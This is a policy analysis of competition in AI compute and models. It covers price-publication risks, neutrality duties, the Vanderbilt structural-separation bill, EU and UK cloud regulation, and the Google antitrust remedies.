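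Public price disclosure can help sellers keep prices high without discussing them. Suppose two providers each earn 10 a month from large customers while both keep prices high. If one offers secret discounts, it earns 18 a month until the other notices and matches them, after which each earns 4. Over two years, keeping prices high earns each provider 240. If the discounts stay secret for a year, the discounter earns 12 × 18 + 12 × 4 = 264, so discounting is more profitable. If a public register reveals the discounts after one month, the discounter earns 18 + 23 × 4 = 110, so neither provider has a reason to offer them.

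In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that buyers would use the figures to get better deals. Within a year of the first publication, average prices of those grades had risen by 15–20%. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard studied the case in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) and found that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They concluded that publication had probably weakened competition, because each firm could now see its rivals' prices.

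The Danish study compares prices before and after publication but has no similar region where the authority published nothing, so something else may have caused the rise. Concrete is also a standard local product, while contracts for AI clusters differ in chips, networks and length. But both markets have few sellers and negotiated discounts. A 15–20% rise would increase the price of a chip-hour from $2.60 to about $3.00–$3.10.

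Publication can also lower prices. After Israel made supermarkets post their prices online in 2015, the economists Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi estimated that prices fell by 4–5%. Shoppers had found it hard to compare prices for whole baskets of goods, whereas large concrete buyers could already ask several firms for quotes. A start-up that rents a few dozen GPUs is more like the shoppers, while OpenAI is more like the concrete buyers. This suggests that publishing prices is fairly safe for small standard rentals but not for large negotiated contracts.

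Publishing average prices gives limited protection to individual firms' prices when there are few sellers. If three providers' average price is $3.00 and one of them charges $2.60, it can work out that the other two average $3.20. US antitrust agencies used to treat shared price data as generally safe if they were more than three months old and came from at least five firms, none of which supplied more than 25% of any figure. They withdrew that guidance in 2023 as too permissive. Price data weighted by share of the whole cloud market would have failed the test because AWS has 26%, and the market for large AI clusters is probably more concentrated. The prices of large contracts are therefore better suited to confidential reports.

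Competitors can sometimes calculate a provider's price from its reported revenue. If a provider reported $4 billion a year from a single funded developer, and the developer's filings showed that it rented 150,000 chips, the price would work out to about $3.04 per chip per hour. A provider with several funded developers could publish the combined percentage of its revenue that comes from them, which would be nearly as useful to investors but would reveal far less to competitors.

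## Equal-treatment duties that leave ownership unchanged

Publishing prices and commitments can show that a provider treats some customers worse than others, but it does not prevent this. An equal-treatment duty, also called a neutrality rule, makes it illegal. The duty is much less disruptive than a break-up because the provider keeps its model business and its shares in developers. But the provider still has reasons to favour some customers, so the rule works only if somebody can detect favouritism.

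### The duty to serve and the ban on discrimination

Ramzanali describes neutrality as two obligations. A duty to serve forbids a provider from turning away a paying customer with a lawful purpose. A ban on unjust discrimination requires it to give similar customers the same price, speed and quality. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) traces the idea to English courts, which have imposed such duties on inns since at least the fourteenth century.

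A duty to serve and a ban on discrimination are each weak without the other. A provider bound only by a duty to serve could charge a rival $20 an hour for chips that everyone else rents for $4. If the rule only banned discrimination, Google could keep its newest TPUs for Gemini and rent none to outsiders, unless the rule counted its own model team as a customer.

Most disputes would be about which customers are similar. A developer that rents 100,000 chips for five years costs less to serve, per chip, than a start-up that wants 50 for a month, and few people would call a lower price for the developer unfair. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have only a handful of customers that size, and the provider tends to own shares in them.

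### Sharing out scarce chips

A provider that receives 10,000 new chips and has orders for 16,000 could fill the same fraction of every order or serve the longest contracts first.

| Customer | Chips ordered | Same fraction for all | Longest contracts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own model team | 6,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| Developer in which it owns shares | 5,000 | 3,125 | 4,000 |
| Five start-ups | 1,000 each | 625 each | None |

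If a provider's own team and its partner hold the longest contracts, serving the longest contracts first can give them every chip in a shortage, even though the same rule applies to every customer. The provider could defend the rule on the grounds that long contracts help it borrow. A neutrality law would have to specify whether contract length is an acceptable reason for priority. If it is, the law would change little in a shortage.

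If the supplier filled the same fraction of each order, customers would order more than they need, and a start-up that needs 1,000 connected chips for a training run may have no use for 625. Selling to the highest bidder does not work either, because the model team's payment goes back to its own parent company. A simpler rule would reserve part of each delivery for short rentals open to anyone. In this example, reserving 10% would give each start-up 200 chips, which is enough to adapt a model but not to train a large one.

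Ramzanali and Rajan write that the FTC found a hyperscaler had pushed a start-up down the queue for chips so that it could serve a partner. This overstates the evidence, because FTC staff did not identify any such start-up.

### Model catalogues

Neutrality rules would also affect the catalogues in which the three hyperscalers offer other companies' models. A duty to serve would require them to list any lawful model that met published technical and security requirements, which would mainly help new developers. A ban on discrimination would cover the fee, the speed of the machines that run the model, and which model a customer gets by default.

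Equal fees are hard to define. If a cloud company keeps 16 cents of each dollar that customers spend on Claude, Anthropic receives 84 cents, while the cloud company's own model team can in effect count the whole dollar as revenue. Charging that team the same fee would only move money within the company.

An equal-treatment rule for cloud companies might also fail to cover restrictions they place on developers. For example, the FTC found a clause that stopped a developer from launching models on its own service first. A neutrality rule for model developers would be more likely to cover this clause, because it favours the cloud company over the developer's other customers.

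### The two Vanderbilt proposals

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, has proposed a neutrality rule for each layer. Ramzanali's September 2025 paper covers cloud providers and also includes a proposal to separate them from their model businesses. *AI Neutrality*, from January 2026, covers companies that sell access to foundation models, large models that other firms can adapt to many uses.

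| | Cloud providers (2025) | Model providers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No discrimination in access, price or quality among similar customers | The same, and it expressly covers speed, usage limits and access to new versions |
| Discounts | No committed-spend discounts or cloud credits | Different prices for different tiers allowed, unless unjust |
| Scarce supply | No priority for preferred customers | No priority for affiliates, investors, firms it has invested in, or partners |
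| Switching | No fees for moving data out | No fees for switching or for using several models |
| Customers' private data | No copying their products with it | No using it to compete with them |
| Publication | Prices with discounts, and policies on refusals and quality | The same |

The ban on committed-spend discounts is the most drastic item. The CMA saw no harm in such discounts in their current form, and few developers would promise a minimum spend without getting a lower price. The 2026 proposal would not ban them, which seems the better choice. Both proposals would require discounts to be published, which could help a few large sellers keep their prices high.

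Ramzanali and Rajan leave the choice of enforcer to Congress, suggesting the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new digital regulator, possibly with a right for state attorneys general and private parties to sue. The FTC could also try to write a rule under its existing powers, but they expect a legal challenge. A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net-neutrality rules for broadband in January 2025 for lack of legal authority, which supports their preference for a new law. For the cloud, Ramzanali draws on legislation with different enforcers, including the 1934 communications law that the FCC applies and a 2021 bill under which the FTC and the Justice Department would have issued joint guidelines.

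The cloud rule would protect only customers who want lawful and reasonable use. The exceptions listed in the model rule would let a provider refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on US sanctions, export-control or security lists. They would also let it comply with court orders and act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. They do not mention caution about a powerful new model, so a developer that gave such a model to a few trusted testers first would have to argue that the difference in access was reasonable.

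The model rule sets no minimum company size, and its definition of a foundation model covers any component that uses statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. Read literally, that includes a two-person company's spam filter. A revenue threshold like the $500 million one in New York's and California's AI laws would exempt small companies.

### The case for neutral model developers

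Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Anthropic's refusal to supply the coding tool Windsurf, whose default model was a version of Claude. In April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million. Within a month of press reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the company five days' notice that its direct access to Claude would end. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company needed to save capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase.

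Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have protected Windsurf. It probably would have, because competing with the provider isn't among the exceptions. But Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as other coding tools. Kaplan's remark would also have made the case unusually easy, since a more careful company would have cited only limited capacity.

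Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep selling applications alongside their models, but would forbid them to cut off or slow down a customer because it competes with those applications. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted net-neutrality rules in 2015. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine out of ten companies in one 2025 intake of the start-up programme Y Combinator were built around AI, nearly all of them on models from these three providers. They add that SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, the leading independent coding tool, a purchase that would give Cursor and Grok a reason to favour each other.

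Opponents reply that no model company leads for long enough to abuse its position. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Anthropic had 40% in 2025, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The 2025 shares give a concentration index of at least 2,834, far above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a "serial monopoly", in which the leader keeps changing, can still do lasting damage, since a start-up may not survive a few bad months.

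Windsurf lost some users but survived. Cognition bought it that July, and Windsurf now offers more than 20 models. An application can usually switch models much faster than a developer can move its training to another cloud, so a neutrality rule would probably help customers who rent compute more than it would help applications.

### The EU's cloud cases

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. On 25 June 2026 the Commission provisionally found that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers. CNA reported on 30 November that a final decision was due within weeks, and the Commission had not announced one by 5 December.

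Neither AWS nor Azure meets the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds. Tyagi (2026), in *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?*, explains that the thresholds suit platforms that connect businesses with consumers, which cloud services don't do. The Commission therefore relied on a broader assessment. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) gives reasons that include the two services' long-standing lead, their investment, their customers' high switching costs and the companies' wider range of products. The Commission also thinks that AI tools and partnerships now often decide which cloud a customer chooses, and that AWS and Azure keep much of the new AI demand within their own ecosystems. The companies' ties with OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore relevant to the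 case, although the Commission isn't reviewing them as mergers.

If the Commission confirms its findings, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. Tyagi considers the duties that apply to cloud services very limited. A gatekeeper may not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them, require them to sign up for another of its main platforms, or make it disproportionately difficult to leave. It must also let customers move their data.

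Gatekeepers also may not rank their own products more favourably. This ban might apply to a model catalogue, but its wording concerns search engines, marketplaces and similar services. None of these duties requires a provider to charge rival developers the same price as its own team or deliver chips to them as quickly. CNA's sources expect additional conditions for AWS and Azure but gave no details. A third Commission investigation is examining whether the existing duties suit cloud services.

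Microsoft replied that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini. This objection is weak for ordinary cloud services in Europe, where TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* gives AWS 30% of the market and Azure 25%. The CMA put Google's UK share below 10% in 2024. The objection is strong for frontier compute, because Google owns the most AI hardware and its cloud would not be subject to the new duties.

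### Overlap with the Data Act

Amazon's main complaint, quoted in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'*, is that the EU already regulates the cloud through the Data Act. The Act applies to cloud providers generally, whatever their market power. Providers can require at most two months' notice from customers who want to leave, and normally have 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching, including for moving data out. The Act also covers making different clouds work together. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some requirements for smaller providers.

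Both laws cover moving data, but the Data Act does not stop a provider from favouring its own products or using customers' data to compete with them. It also does little for a frontier developer, because it limits switching charges but doesn't count penalties for ending a contract early among them. Moving 10 petabytes of training data at 5 cents a gigabyte would cost $500,000, while a developer that had used half of a $1 billion spending commitment could still owe $500 million if it left.

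### The UK's choice of voluntary steps

In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status" in cloud services. To give a company this status, the CMA must find substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK (Legal 500, *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software*, 2026). Conduct rules for a company with this status could include a duty of equal treatment.

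The CMA's board decided on 25 March 2026 not to open the cloud investigations for now. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), AWS and Microsoft had offered to remove data-transfer fees for UK customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The board instead opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, where it saw no material progress on the high prices that Microsoft charges rival cloud providers. A final decision in that investigation is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

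In October the CMA reported that the cloud companies had taken material steps but could do more, especially on managing users' identities and access across clouds. It will report again in spring 2027. Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its position in cloud did not justify designation, according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. But the CMA had kept open the possibility of a full investigation.

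Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. In Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group whose members include Google, calls for binding rules that give rival clouds the same software prices as Azure and the same performance "without any degradation or delay". That would be an equal-treatment duty, but it would apply to Windows and databases. The voluntary steps on cloud services concern switching and connections, and none of them deals with who gets scarce AI chips.

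### Finding hidden favouritism

Customers notice when a provider cuts them off, but they are much less likely to notice when it supplies chips to someone else sooner. In 2007 a customer of the American broadband company Comcast recorded his own internet traffic and discovered that the company was interfering with file sharing. A developer waiting for a cluster can't run a similar test because it can't see other customers' orders.

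| Type of favouritism | Records that would reveal it | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier delivery of chips | Order, promised and delivery dates for every large contract | Only its own dates |
| Moving up the queue | Log of manual changes to the allocation system, with reasons | Nothing |
| Early access to a new chip or model | Date when the first internal team could use it | Usually only the public launch |
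| Slower or weaker service | Response times, usage limits and exact model version for the provider's own products and outsiders | Its own results |

Statistical tests would work well for checking equal treatment in access to models. Suppose a model provider's own application gets answers in 400 milliseconds on average and outside applications get them in 420, with individual times typically varying by 200 milliseconds. With 10,000 requests from each group, the 20-millisecond gap is about seven times the difference that chance would typically produce.

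Providers deliver too few large clusters for a regulator to reliably detect favoritism by comparing delivery times. Suppose a provider delivers twelve a year, four to affiliates after an average of 10 weeks and eight to others after an average of 14, with a standard deviation of six weeks. A gap that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. It would take around 40 contracts, or more than three years of deliveries, to make the gap convincing, and by then the chips would be out of date. A regulator would therefore need to read internal messages and allocation logs, as FTC staff did, and ask the provider to justify each exception to its published queue.

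European telecoms regulators can impose a stricter rule called equivalence of inputs. It requires a company's retail business to order the same product as its rivals, through the same systems, at the same price and with the same delays. For compute, the provider's model team would have to reserve chips through the same portal as customers. This would leave much less favoritism to detect, but it could obstruct useful cooperation, such as Google's engineers adjusting a new TPU and a new Gemini model to each other before launch.

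### Whether neutrality needs separate accounts

A regulator can check queues, delivery dates and model versions without knowing what a chip-hour costs. It can also compare what Anthropic and an unrelated developer pay, because AWS invoices both. A neutrality duty could therefore work reasonably well for partnerships, even without accounting separation, if the regulator can see the contracts.

An equal-treatment duty works less well when the provider supplies its own model team. If the team pays nothing for its chips, there is no price to compare with what rivals pay. If it does pay, the money stays in the group. Suppose a provider raises its price from $2.60 to $4 per chip-hour for everyone, including its own team. It has treated all buyers equally, but a rival that uses 100 million chip-hours pays an extra $140 million, while the group as a whole pays nothing extra.

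To catch this, a regulator would have to test for a margin squeeze at the $4 price, which requires separate accounts for the model business. Ramzanali's cloud proposal avoids much of this problem by also separating the businesses, so the provider no longer has a model team to favour.

Model developers that sell applications raise the same difficulty. Anthropic sells its coding tool, Claude Code, partly by monthly subscription, while outside coding tools generally pay for Claude by the token. If a $100 subscription covered work that would cost an outside tool $300 in tokens, the tool could not match that price without losing money. An equal-treatment rule that compared only the prices outside customers pay would allow this.

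## Structural separation: what would be split, and the arguments for and against

An equal-treatment duty bars a compute provider from favouring its own models, but the provider could still profit from doing so. Structural separation removes that incentive by prohibiting one owner from holding both the compute business and the model business. It is the most drastic of the proposed rules, though a regulator can choose weaker versions that let the owner keep both.

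### Four degrees of separation

Amazon's cloud and Amazon's own model team show how far a split can go.

| Degree | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Amazon reports the costs and profits of each business | One management and one staff |
| Separate unit | The model team gets its own managers and orders chips as outside customers do | One company with one board |
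| Separate company | Each business has its own board, contracts and debts | Amazon owns both and collects both profits |
| Separate owners | Different shareholders own each business | The two can still sign contracts with each other |

Only a change of ownership removes the motive for favouritism. If Amazon's cloud business overcharges everyone, including Amazon's own model team, the team's overpayment comes back to Amazon as long as it owns both, while outside developers get nothing back.

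A parent can also weaken the motive gradually by selling part of its model company. In the earlier example of a refusal to supply, the provider made 20 on each unit of compute and 40 on each unit of its model. Half of the rival's customers switched to it, so it gained 30 for every 20 it gave up. If it owned only half of the model company, it would gain 0.5 × (20 + 20) = 20 and break even. If it owned a quarter, it would gain only 15 and lose money by refusing.

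Companies often separate a business through a spin-off, giving shares in it to their existing shareholders. The same people own both companies at first. The two groups of shareholders become more different as the shares trade, but some overlap would remain because index funds own shares in almost every large American company. The new boards would no longer answer to a common parent, which probably matters more than the remaining overlap.

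Companies with separate owners can still favour each other by contract. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 without owning the company, and a stand-alone Azure could sign the same deal. Separation therefore works better combined with an equal-treatment duty than as a substitute for one.

### The separation clause in the Vanderbilt bill

Section 101 of Ramzanali's sample bill would bar a covered cloud provider from owning, controlling or having a beneficial interest in a business that develops, sells, makes available or uses an AI model, an AI application or finished software rented over the internet. The ban would take effect twelve months after enactment. It would cover every company that sells infrastructure or platform services, whatever its size, and anyone who owns, controls or has a beneficial interest in such a company. Alphabet would therefore count as a cloud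 provider even if it moved Google Cloud into a subsidiary.

Ramzanali draws the line above platform services because everything higher up depends on them, and because he thinks separating them from rented servers is impractical. The federal standards agency, NIST, would publish a list of common infrastructure and platform products within six months, but the ban would take effect with or without it. He adapted the clause from the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a 2021 House bill, but dropped the step in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would decide platform by platform which companies the bill covered.

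The bill's one exception lets a provider build and use AI solely to improve its own operations, for example to predict which disks will fail, as long as it does not offer the AI to customers.

After the same 12 months, no director, employee, agent or contractor could work at the same time for a cloud provider and for a business the provider has to give up. This would end arrangements like those in the FTC's study, where companies placed engineers inside each other's teams. An engineer could still leave AWS and immediately join the new model company, taking what she knows with her.

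The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the law. Anyone it protects, including developers, could also sue for three times their losses plus legal costs.

The ban covers businesses that use AI as well as teams that build models. Amazon could still use AI to schedule its warehouses, because the exception covers the operations of a provider's owner. But an AI shopping assistant on its website would break the rule, and so would AI answers in Google Search. In practice, Amazon and Alphabet would have to give up their cloud businesses entirely.

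The words "makes available" cause a different problem. AWS sells its customers access to Claude, and sales through the three big clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Read literally, the clause would end those sales, even though Anthropic built the model. Unless Congress added an exception for reselling other companies' models, a ban that Ramzanali meant to protect independent developers would take away the main sales channel of the largest one.

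The bill may also miss some frontier compute. It borrows NIST's definition of cloud computing, which describes on-demand access to a shared pool of machines. A developer that leases a whole cluster for five years isn't sharing it and didn't get it on demand. The bill would still cover the hyperscalers because they also sell ordinary cloud services. But a company that only leases entire clusters could argue that it isn't a cloud provider.

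### Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta under the bill

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and would own 23.8% after converting all its notes, both below the bill's 25% test for control. Its shares carry no votes, so it could not use them to appoint directors either.

The bill applies the same threshold to a company's assets on dissolution, where the result is less certain because Amazon's notes rank ahead of shares. Suppose Anthropic closed with $100 billion left after its other debts, and Amazon held notes worth $15 billion. Amazon would collect the $15 billion and then 14.7% of the remaining $85 billion, or about $27.5 billion in all, which is more than a quarter. Whether Amazon controls Anthropic under this test would depend on how much Anthropic was worth when it failed, which nobody can know in advance.

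The bill also counts anyone who can decide a company's important matters, whatever their percentage. Amazon owns 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google 31.6%, according to Asianet Newsable. Together they could probably block a change that harmed that class, because Delaware law generally gives even holders of non-voting shares a vote on such changes. Ramzanali took the "important matters" test from foreign-investment rules, which do not normally treat that sort of protection as control.

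Amazon would more likely fall under "beneficial interest", which means access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions. Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms. But the definition is unworkable as written because it doesn't mention ownership. A provider has to know a developer's plans years ahead to build data centres for it, so every large compute contract would give the provider a beneficial interest in its customer, and the bill would forbid the relationship.

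The definition of beneficial interest would also cover developers that have sensitive information about their cloud providers. Some developers in the FTC's study had such information because they advised on the design of their provider's next chips. Each would therefore have a beneficial interest in a cloud company, become a covered cloud provider itself, and have to give up its models. Courts would be reluctant to reach that result, and Congress could avoid it by counting only information or influence that comes with shares or debt. Amazon would then have to give up either its stake in Anthropic or some of its information about the company.

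Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was roughly 27% in October 2025, above the 25% threshold, though later share issues may have reduced it. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, which would probably amount to a beneficial interest even if its stake fell below the threshold.

The bill doesn't specify how Google's chips would be divided between Google and the new cloud company. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them at the end of 2025. If Google kept most of its machines for its own use, the cloud company would start out short of capacity. It would also have to buy TPUs, Google's AI chips, from its former parent, because the bill doesn't separate chip design from either business.

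The split would stop Google's cloud business from subsidising Gemini, but Google could still fund Gemini from other profits. Advertising brought in about 73% of Alphabet's revenue last year, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Independent developers would therefore still face a rival with a very rich parent. Under this clause, a Google without a cloud business would also be free to buy more of Anthropic.

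Meta would keep everything, because the bill exempts private clouds and Meta's data centres mostly serve its own products. It does so because companies of all sizes run their own machines and, in Ramzanali's view, do not distort the market by doing so. He accepts that the exemption leaves some vertical integration in place, citing Meta as the example.

The exemption would end on the day Meta began renting out spare machines. SpaceX began doing so in 2026. Under the bill, it would have had to choose between selling compute and owning the Grok models, and it might well have chosen not to rent out its machines. In that case, Anthropic, which rents from SpaceX, would have had one fewer supplier. The bill would also cover CoreWeave, because in 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers.

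### The case for separation

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, gave six reasons for structural separation in a 2019 law review article, *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*. She was writing about digital platforms such as Amazon's marketplace. Ramzanali applies all six reasons to the cloud, where some fit better than others.

Her first reason, ending conflicts of interest, is the strongest here. A provider with no model business can't profit by steering customers towards its own model. With the numbers used above, it would lose 20 by refusing to serve a developer and recover only 10, when other developers rented more compute to serve that developer's former customers. In a shortage, it might still serve its largest customers first for ordinary commercial reasons.

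The second reason for separation is to stop a company from using the profits of a dominant business to take over another one. This applies to AWS and Azure, which have earned high returns for years. It is less persuasive for Google, which could still use its advertising money.

Khan also argues that separation keeps essential systems resilient. A failed investment in AI models could hurt a cloud company that hospitals and banks depend on, and separate ownership would contain the loss. A vertical split would do little about outages, the more familiar danger, because it would leave three large clouds, each serving as many customers as before.

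Her fourth reason is diversity. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, develops this argument for AI. They expect integrated companies to reduce the number of firms offering services higher up the supply chain, leaving customers with less choice and fewer new ideas. They also think more competition could produce applications that are less biased or protect privacy better, because some customers would prefer them. So far the number of strong developers has not fallen, and two of the leading ones rent their compute.

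Her fifth reason is about power. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a few companies could shape what the public reads and hears while using their wealth to influence politics. An antitrust case based only on prices would not address this.

The sixth argument for separation is that it is easy to administer. A regulator can check ownership from a share register, whereas checking for hidden favouritism means reading allocation logs and internal messages year after year. But this depends on a clear line between the businesses, and the problems with Ramzanali's definitions suggest that drawing one would take a lot of work.

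Narechania and Sitaraman treat separation as one tool among several, including interoperability rules, price regulation, cooperatives and a publicly owned cloud. They reject the idea that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that its supply chain has been fairly stable. That argument has held up well for cloud services, where the same three companies have had roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of the market since 2023, but less well for chips, where the leading developers now plan to buy much more from Nvidia's rivals.

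Two campaign groups have made similar proposals. In 2023, the AI Now Institute asked the FTC to explore separating the largest cloud companies from their commercial AI models (Vipra and Myers West, *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, 2023). It expected this to reduce self-preferencing and remove the incentive to tie compute and models together. In 2025, the Open Markets Institute, which opposes monopolies, called for both separation and neutrality rules in the cloud.

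Their evidence on self-preferencing was thin. They pointed out that providers have an incentive to reserve scarce chips for their own models or those of their partners, and cited a press report that Microsoft was rationing AI hardware among its internal teams. The report shows how severe the shortage was but not that outsiders did worse, and if anything it suggests that Microsoft's own staff went short too.

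### Efficiency and where to draw the line

*The Cloud is Not a Railroad*, published by High Scalability, is the best-argued objection from an engineer's point of view. It is a reply to the writer Cory Doctorow's comparison of cloud companies with railways. The article argues that a railway is fixed, whereas a cloud is a changing collection of services built on one another, and no official could find where the platform ends. Its example is Nitro, a combination of special hardware and software that AWS designed to make its servers faster and more secure. AWS had a reason to develop Nitro because the company could use it across everything it sold.

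Ramzanali's bill would leave servers, databases and development tools together in the cloud company, so the company would keep Nitro, which runs inside the servers. High Scalability mainly criticized a stricter proposal, under which a cloud company could do little more than rent out machines. Its point that there is no clear dividing line is harder to dismiss for AI. Synergy counts Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market. If Anthropic's tools for building on Claude are a platform service, Anthropic is a cloud provider that owns a model, and Ramzanali's bill would break it up.

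The article also argues that separation could reduce investment. Cloud companies spend huge sums on data centres, and if outsiders sold the profitable services on top, the owner might not earn enough to keep building and might live off its existing data centres, like a telephone company with an old network. This risk depends on how much profit comes from the machines alone, which AWS, Microsoft and Google do not publish. The article also predicts longer outages, with each company blaming the other, which seems likely at least at first.

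For frontier AI, the main efficiency that separation could reduce is designing chips and models together. Google does this inside one company, but Anthropic trains on both Google's and Amazon's chips as a customer, and OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. So arm's-length dealing evidently works, though perhaps more slowly. Separation could also bring back a double markup, where two companies with market power each add their own profit, but a long-term contract with a spending commitment can remove most of it.

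Meyers and Bourreau, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, describe a benefit of integration that would be harder to replace with contracts. A hyperscaler can use the same buildings and power for ordinary cloud customers, AI customers and its own products, so a fall in one kind of demand is less dangerous. A cloud company separated from its parent would lose a dependable customer. Lenders would probably want it to sign more long contracts with big developers, which would make it more dependent on them.

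They are more cautious about intervention in general. They found little evidence that hyperscalers have an incentive to harm developers, since the clouds let their partners work with competitors and sell rival products. They suggest that one reason for this openness is that nobody knows which AI products will matter most, and each hyperscaler would rather keep the field open than see another one win it. They want authorities to judge practices case by case and keep the hyperscalers competing hard with one another, rather than reduce their influence for its own sake.

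This explains the present well, and Microsoft's decision to give up its exclusive rights over OpenAI's computing fits it. But it also implies that the good behaviour may not last, because the leaders will have less reason to stay open once it is clear who is winning. By then their customers will have committed hundreds of billions of dollars. Meyers and Bourreau recognise this danger and ask authorities to be ready to act quickly, but the Google cases suggest that American courts, at least, move slowly.

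### Money for developers and competition with China

Cloud companies have been among the largest investors in model developers, so a ban on owning them could cut off funds. The sample bill would restrict this funding less than it seems to. If Congress repaired the definition of beneficial interest, a cloud company could still hold up to a quarter of a developer, as long as the stake gave it no sensitive information or influence. Circular deals like those between Amazon and Anthropic could therefore continue.

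Small developers would bear most of the loss. Anthropic can now raise money by selling shares to the public, but a start-up has fewer alternatives. Another part of the same bill would ban the free cloud credits that many start-ups rely on.

Selling the existing stakes would create a separate problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values them at more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Sellers with a known deadline get poor prices, and such large sales could depress Anthropic's shares when it wanted to raise money. Amazon and Google could avoid a sale by distributing the shares to their own shareholders.

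Ramzanali argues that breaking up the parent companies might also benefit shareholders. Investors often value a group of unrelated businesses at less than the sum of its parts, and some customers hesitate to buy cloud services from a competitor. Business commentators have been predicting an AWS spin-off since at least 2018. Amazon's board could have spun it off but hasn't, which is some evidence that it sees more value in keeping the company together.

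Another objection is that a break-up would weaken American companies in competition with China. Ramzanali answers that an inefficient cloud market already harms American AI. Narechania and Sitaraman add that relying on one or two suppliers makes a country fragile, because a supplier's failure would affect critical infrastructure.

The United States has a wide lead in hardware. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and a change of ownership would not move any chips abroad. But construction could fall behind if managers spent the 12 months before the deadline dividing up staff, contracts and data centres. Such a delay would do more harm than usual because capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Meanwhile, Alibaba, which rents out cloud capacity and builds the Qwen models, could remain integrated in China.

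### The Google cases

Opponents of new legislation say antitrust law can already deal with companies that abuse their position. Two recent cases against Google test this claim. In each, a federal judge found that Google held an illegal monopoly but declined to break it up.

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share search data with competitors but did not require it to sell its Chrome browser. Google is appealing, according to Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*. The second case concerned advertising on other companies' websites. Google owns both the software that websites use to offer their advertising space and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for it. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two.

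The Justice Department asked the judge to make Google sell AdX. In an opinion unsealed on 16 September 2026, she declined, calling structural remedies "neither realistic nor needed". National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she followed a test from the government's case against Microsoft about 25 years ago, which requires a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court orders a break-up. The government failed the test because Google had gained its position partly by lawful means. She also concluded that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", as National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* reports.

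Her order instead resembles a strict equal-treatment duty. Google must send AdX bids to rival website software on the same terms as to its own, and must let websites set different minimum prices on different exchanges. The government's expert expected the second change alone to cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will check compliance for six years, rather than the 15 the Justice Department wanted.

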